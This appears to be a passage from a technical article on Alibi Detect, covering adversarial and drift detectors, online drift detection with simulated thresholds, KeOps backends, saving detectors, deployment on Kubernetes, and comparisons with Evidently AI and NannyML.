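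This works because the attacker tailored the alteration to the original pixels. The reconstruction may look like noise to a person and lie in a different part of the space of possible images, where the alteration has much less effect.

Vacanti and Van Looveren tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Carlini–Wagner and SLIDE were the most powerful of the three attacks they used. The table shows the results for Carlini–Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. The last column is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen original.

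| Images | Accuracy before attack | After attack | With ordinary autoencoder | With prediction-matching autoencoder | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 0.6% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 0.999 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.6% | 10.5% | 91.7% | 92.1% | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.2% | 0.0% | 16.5% | 80.5% | 0.930 |

The new training goal made little difference on the two simpler datasets, where an ordinary autoencoder did nearly as well. On CIFAR-10, the new training goal accounted for almost all of the improvement, although about one prediction in five was still wrong after correction. SLIDE, an attack that repeatedly changes the most influential pixels, was harder to detect there, with a score of 0.888, but the method restored accuracy to 81.6%. These attacks date from 2019 or earlier and the images are tiny, so the results are weak evidence of how the detector would handle newer attacks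 on full-sized photographs. Attackers who know how the detector works are also harder to defend against.

The library's other adversarial detector uses model distillation, which means training a second, usually simpler, classifier to imitate the monitored one. It scores each input by how far the two classifiers' predictions diverge, without reconstructing the input. The classifiers should agree on normal inputs, but an input altered to fool the monitored classifier may not fool the second one in the same way.

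### Using the scores to find harmful drift

Both adversarial scores can also help distinguish harmful drift from harmless drift without labels for the new inputs. The operator scores the reference data and the new batch, then runs a drift test on the scores instead of the inputs. Seldon calls drift found this way "malicious", although the cause may be blur or a dirty lens rather than an attacker.

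Vacanti and Van Looveren tested the adversarial autoencoder's score on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions at five levels of severity. They compared photographs that the classifier got wrong only after corruption with photographs for which its prediction stayed the same. The average score of the first group was roughly three to six times that of the second, depending on severity. A K–S test found a difference between the two groups' scores at every level, with a p-value that rounded to zero. Because there were so many photographs, this result doesn't show that the score can pick out each wrong prediction.

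The average score for harmed photographs fell slightly as corruption became more severe, because the classifier's predictions for a photograph and its reconstruction differed less after strong corruption. A higher score therefore doesn't mean worse corruption, and an operator who wants to know whether drift is getting worse should watch how many inputs have high scores as well as how high the scores are.

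## Running the detectors on live models

If the bank tested its loan applications weekly instead of daily, false alarms at the 0.05 level would occur about once every 20 weeks instead of every 20 days. Each test would also detect smaller changes because it had more data, but a serious change that began on a Monday could go unnoticed until the end of the week. Seldon's *Online Drift Detection on the Wine Quality Dataset* describes the same trade-off, in which small batches miss slight drift and large ones delay the response to severe drift.

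The bank could instead test the latest 100 applications each time a new one arrives. The offline detectors are poorly suited to this because running a permutation test for every application takes too much computation. Two successive tests would also share 99 of their 100 applications, so their results would be too closely correlated for the threshold to give a known rate of false alarms. Alibi Detect has separate online detectors for this purpose.

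### How an online detector works

An online detector keeps a window of the most recent data points. Each new point replaces the oldest one, and the detector updates a test statistic, such as MMD², that compares the window with the reference data. It reports drift when the statistic exceeds a threshold.

The user chooses an expected run-time (ERT) instead of a p-value. The ERT is the average number of data points the detector processes before a false alarm when nothing has changed. If a model receives one request a second, an ERT of 86,400 means about one false alarm a day. A higher ERT gives fewer false alarms but slows the detector's response to real drift.

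The detector is designed to have the same small chance of a false alarm at every step, 1/ERT (expected run time), so false alarms come at irregular intervals. With an ERT of 86,400 and one step per second, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is about 63%. Because the rate is constant, an alarm in the first hour is as strong evidence of drift as one a month later.

Updating the statistic takes little computation because the similarities among the reference points never change, and the detector sums them only once. With 951 reference points and a window of 25, each new arrival requires about 1,000 new similarities, compared with nearly half a million if the detector started from scratch.

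### Setting the thresholds by simulation

The method for choosing the thresholds comes from *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021). They point out that a single fixed threshold gives the wrong rate of false alarms. If one window passes the test, the next will probably pass too, because it contains almost the same data. False alarms after the first test are therefore rarer than the user asked for, and the detector takes longer than necessary to detect drift.

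The method makes many short artificial streams from the reference data. With 1,000 reference points and a window of 25, each simulation draws 49 points at random as a stream and keeps the other 951 as the reference. The window fits at 25 positions along the stream, and the method calculates the statistic at each.

Suppose the user wants an ERT of 128. The first threshold is the value that one simulation in 128 exceeds at the first position. The method discards those simulations, since a real detector would already have raised an alarm. It then sets the second threshold so that one in 128 of the remaining simulations exceeds it at the second position, and so on. Of 25,000 initial simulations, more than 20,000 are left for the last threshold. The detector uses that threshold from then on, because the overlap with earlier windows no longer increases.

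The detector can start testing with the first live data point because it fills its window beforehand with reference points it has set aside. Live data gradually replace these points.

Seldon recommends using about ten times as many reference points as the ERT, and its *Online Maximum Mean Discrepancy* recommends the same ratio for simulations. An ERT of 86,400 would therefore call for 864,000 of each. If the bank receives 100 applications a day, a year's reference data would support an ERT of 3,650, or about one false alarm every five weeks. The advice looks cautious, since Cobb and colleagues came close to their target ERTs, which went up to 1,024, with only 1,000 reference points.

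### How well the method works

Cobb and colleagues compared their method with two earlier online detectors, the B-statistic and LSDD-Inc. The B-statistic uses an estimate of MMD that takes less computation. LSDD-Inc uses the least-squares density difference (LSDD), which squares the difference between two probability densities at every point and adds up the results. They tested the detectors on artificial data with four kinds of change, two in bell-curve data with 20 features and two in points spread evenly over a square. They averaged 50,000 runs for each target ERT.

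The middle columns of the table show how far the average run-time was from the target when nothing changed. The last two columns show how much sooner the alarm came when there was a change, with 100% meaning an instant alarm.

| Detector | Run-time error, bell-curve data | Run-time error, square | Sooner, shifted averages | Sooner, hollowed-out square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-statistic | 25.3% | 20.1% | 95.1% | 56.2% |
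| MMD with simulated thresholds | 1.0% | 1.0% | 95.1% | 56.0% |
| LSDD-Inc | 20.2% | 18.7% | 93.6% | 52.2% |
| LSDD with simulated thresholds | 1.0% | 1.4% | 95.0% | 70.0% |

The new thresholds made the false-alarm rate far more accurate, but with MMD they did not make detection faster. With LSDD both improved, although the comparison exaggerates the gain in speed because Cobb and colleagues had to run LSDD-Inc with a reference sample of only 25 points. With the full sample, its run-times were orders of magnitude too long.

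The MMD version was also tested on tissue scans that a classifier would label benign or cancerous. The normal data came from three hospitals and the drifted data from a fourth, where earlier research had found that such classifiers did worse. An autoencoder reduced each scan to 32 numbers. With a window of 100 and an ERT of 5,000, the detector ran for an average of 4,949 scans before a false alarm. Once the scans came from the fourth hospital, it raised the alarm after an average of 52.8 scans, when the new scans filled only about half the window.

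The switch was sudden and complete, which makes it quicker to detect. A hospital's overnight scanner replacement might be detected about as quickly, but a scanner that slowly lost its calibration would take longer to set off an alarm.

### Choosing a statistic and a window

Four statistics have online versions. MMD and LSDD compare whole data points, while Cramér–von Mises and Fisher's exact test work on one feature at a time. The Cramér–von Mises detector (*alibi_detect.cd.cvm_online*) is for continuous numbers. It resembles the K–S test but uses the whole gap between the two cumulative distributions, not only its widest point. Fisher's exact test is for yes-or-no data. An operator who gets the correct answers quickly could give it a record of which predictions were right, to detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. The learned-kernel, classifier and context-aware detectors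 work only on batches.

Seldon's wine example used chemical measurements of white wines as the reference data and red wines as the drifted data. With an ERT of 50 and a window of ten, Seldon reported that MMD had an average run-time of 48.5 wines without drift and 6.0 with it, over 250 runs. The averages for LSDD were 51.6 and 4.3. LSDD had three times as much reference data and used all 11 measurements, while MMD used a two-number summary of each wine, so these results don't show that LSDD is better.

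Small windows respond faster to severe drift, while large ones can detect slighter drift. Suppose the share of students among the bank's applicants rises from 10% to 20%. A window of 25 applications would then contain five students on average, but even before the change it would have contained five or more about one time in ten. A window of 400 would go from about 40 students to about 80, which would almost never happen by chance. However, at 100 applications a day, it would take four days to fill with new data. The two single-feature detectors accept several window sizes at once, which reduces the need to choose one.

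*Maximum Mean Discrepancy on Exponential Windows for Online Change Detection* (2022) describes a method that stores summaries of past data in windows of different sizes instead of using a fixed window. It scored better than competing detectors on four of five datasets, but Alibi Detect does not include it.

### Backends and large samples

Several detectors need a backend, the numerical library that does the computation. Batch MMD and the learned kernel detector can run on TensorFlow, PyTorch or KeOps. Online MMD and LSDD can run only on TensorFlow or PyTorch. Users have to install PyTorch or KeOps themselves. The K–S detector needs none of these backends, so a team that only tests tabular data one feature at a time doesn't have to choose one.

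KeOps matters for large samples. The permutation test in batch MMD uses the same similarities for every shuffle, so it is quickest to calculate them once and store them in a matrix with a row and a column for every point in both samples. Doubling the number of points quadruples the size of the matrix. For two samples of 10,000 points, the matrix has 400 million entries and needs 1.6 gigabytes at four bytes each. For two samples of 100,000, it would need 160 gigabytes, far more than a consumer graphics card can hold.

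KeOps stores a formula for the matrix instead. It calculates the entries as it adds them up and never holds them all in memory. The number of similarities still grows with the square of the sample size, so large tests take much longer than small ones.

Seldon's *Scaling up drift detection with KeOps* compared PyTorch and KeOps on one consumer graphics card, an RTX 2080 Ti. PyTorch ran out of memory at a little over 10,000 points per sample, while KeOps handled 100,000, the largest size tested. KeOps's speed advantage grew with sample size but shrank as the number of features rose from 2 to 50. It remained large when the reference sample was ten times the size of the new batch, even though PyTorch can calculate the reference part of the matrix in advance and KeOps cannot. The learned kernel could handle 100,000 points per sample on PyTorch too, because it calculates its matrix in pieces.

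Seldon's *Alibi Detect v0.11.0*, which announced the addition of KeOps, puts the practical limit in the hundreds of thousands of points on a single consumer GPU. The bank would take years to collect that many applications, so KeOps is mainly useful for busier services.

### Saving a detector

A team usually sets up a detector on one machine and runs it on another, so it has to save the detector in between. The library saves a drift detector as a folder containing a text file, `config.toml`, which a person can read and edit. For the bank it might contain:

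```toml
name = "MMDDrift"
x_ref = "last_year.npy"
p_val = 0.01
backend = "pytorch"
```

The file also records which threshold and reference data were in use on a given date, which could help if an auditor asks why the bank missed a change. Outlier and adversarial detectors don't have this advantage, because the library saves them in dill, a Python format that people cannot read. It also saves any custom preprocessing function for a drift detector as a dill file. Loading a dill file can run any code it contains, so a team should load only files it trusts. Seldon advises saving and loading with the same versions of Alibi Detect, Python and other packages.

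Online detectors also have to keep track of their current window. Since version 0.11.0, users have been able to save this state and reload it after a restart. Without the saved state, the detector would start again with a window full of reference data and could take longer to detect drift that was already under way.

### From a request to an alert

*Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2020) describes how to run detectors beside a model without slowing it down. The design uses Seldon Core or KServe (then called KFServing), two systems for running models on Kubernetes, which manages programs across a group of computers.

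In the bank's case, the model would receive an application and return a score as usual. Meanwhile, a logger would send a copy of both to a broker, a program that distributes messages. The broker is part of Knative, an add-on to Kubernetes. Rules called triggers determine which messages go to which detector. If a detector found drift, it would send its own message, which another trigger could forward to an alerting system or to storage. KServe's *Deploy InferenceService with Alibi Outlier/Drift Detector* describes the same arrangement.

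The applicant never has to wait for the detector, but the bank may act on the score before it learns whether the application is an outlier.

Knative can also start more copies of a detector when traffic is heavy and shut them all down when there is none. This suits a detector that checks each input separately but causes problems for an online drift detector. If three copies share the traffic, each has its own window and receives only a third of the requests, so the system needs roughly three times as many requests to detect a change. If the last copy shuts down, its window is lost unless somebody has saved it. Klaise and colleagues warn of a similar problem with running performance metrics.

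A newer version, Seldon Core 2, lets the operator choose which results the caller waits for. Seldon's *Production image classifier with drift and outlier monitoring* connects a CIFAR-10 classifier to a VAE outlier detector and a K–S drift detector. The outlier results go back to the caller with the predictions, so an application could send a suspicious input to a staff member. The drift detector waits until it has 20 images, then writes its result to a stream in Kafka, a messaging system. The operator must connect that stream to an alerting system.

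Seldon sent three sets of images through this pipeline. Twenty ordinary photographs produced no alarms. Twenty strongly brightened ones set off the drift detector but not the outlier detector. The outlier detector flagged a single photograph with a patch of random noise. The pipeline worked as intended, but brightening reduced accuracy the least of the corruptions Seldon measured on CIFAR-10. Repeated tests on batches of 20 would also raise the risk of false alarms. At 1,000 images an hour, the detector would run 50 tests, and a threshold of 0.05 would allow up to 2.5 false alarms.

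These demonstrations use public images, so they don't show how often the detectors would catch harmful drift in a working business. Seldon's commercial platform supported only the library's offline drift detectors, according to the company's *Data Drift Detection*. Seldon's *Release 1.19.0 Highlights*, for the older line of Seldon Core, reports that the company moved its Alibi Detect server to Python 3.12 but deprecated the ready-made version for graphics cards.

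### Comparisons with other tools

*Open-Source Drift Detection Tools in Action* (Müller, Abdelaal and Stjelja, April 2024) compared Alibi Detect with Evidently AI and NannyML, two other Python tools for monitoring models. Alibi Detect's licence had changed three months earlier, so the description "open-source" was slightly out of date.

Müller and colleagues used two sets of measurements from real buildings. The first had 46,555 readings of carbon dioxide, temperature and occupancy in one room, before and after a change to the ventilation in May 2021. They judged that carbon dioxide and temperature had drifted but occupancy had not. The second had heat consumption and outdoor temperature for a university building in Finland, with one year as reference data and the next two as new data. They judged that both variables had drifted. A method counted as correct if its results matched these judgements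 for every variable.

| Tool | Methods correct, room | Methods correct, university building | Average time per method, university building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidently AI | 6 of 11 | 9 of 12 | 48 ms |
| NannyML | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 58 ms |
| Alibi Detect | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 9,220 ms |

Alibi Detect's K–S test was correct both times. Its Cramér–von Mises test also reported drift in occupancy. The table's counts exclude spot-the-diff, which gave one result for each dataset as a whole. It found drift in the room data but not in the university building data, where its p-value was 0.07.

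Alibi Detect was about 190 times slower than Evidently AI in the timings. Müller and colleagues attribute this to spot-the-diff, which trains a classifier, while the other tools ran only simple statistical tests. For the K–S test, Alibi Detect and Evidently AI call the same function from SciPy, a scientific library for Python, so there is little reason to expect a difference in speed or accuracy.

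The accuracy scores are also uncertain because Müller and colleagues decided which variables had drifted largely from charts and averages. Cramér–von Mises detected a change in occupancy, which was counted as an error, but three of Evidently AI's other tests also detected one, so the change may have been real but small. Alternatively, the p-values may have been too low, because these tests assume independent readings, and readings taken three minutes apart are far from independent.

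The practical differences are more useful for choosing a tool. Evidently AI produces visual reports and connects to many other systems. NannyML shows when drift occurred and can estimate a model's accuracy without knowing the correct answers. Müller and colleagues recommended using the two together. They criticised Alibi Detect for lacking charts and taking extra work to set up, but it was the only one of the three that could handle images. Their tests did not cover MMD, the learned kernel or any online detector, so they provide little evidence about the methods that distinguish Alibi Detect from the other two.

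Another option is Frouros, an open-source Python library designed to detect both concept drift and changes in the data, and to work with any machine-learning framework (Céspedes Sisniega and López García, 2022). Any of these tools could run the simple tests on each feature of the bank's loan forms. A team has a stronger reason to pick Alibi Detect if it needs to monitor photographs, or to test each request as it arrives with a chosen rate of false alarms.
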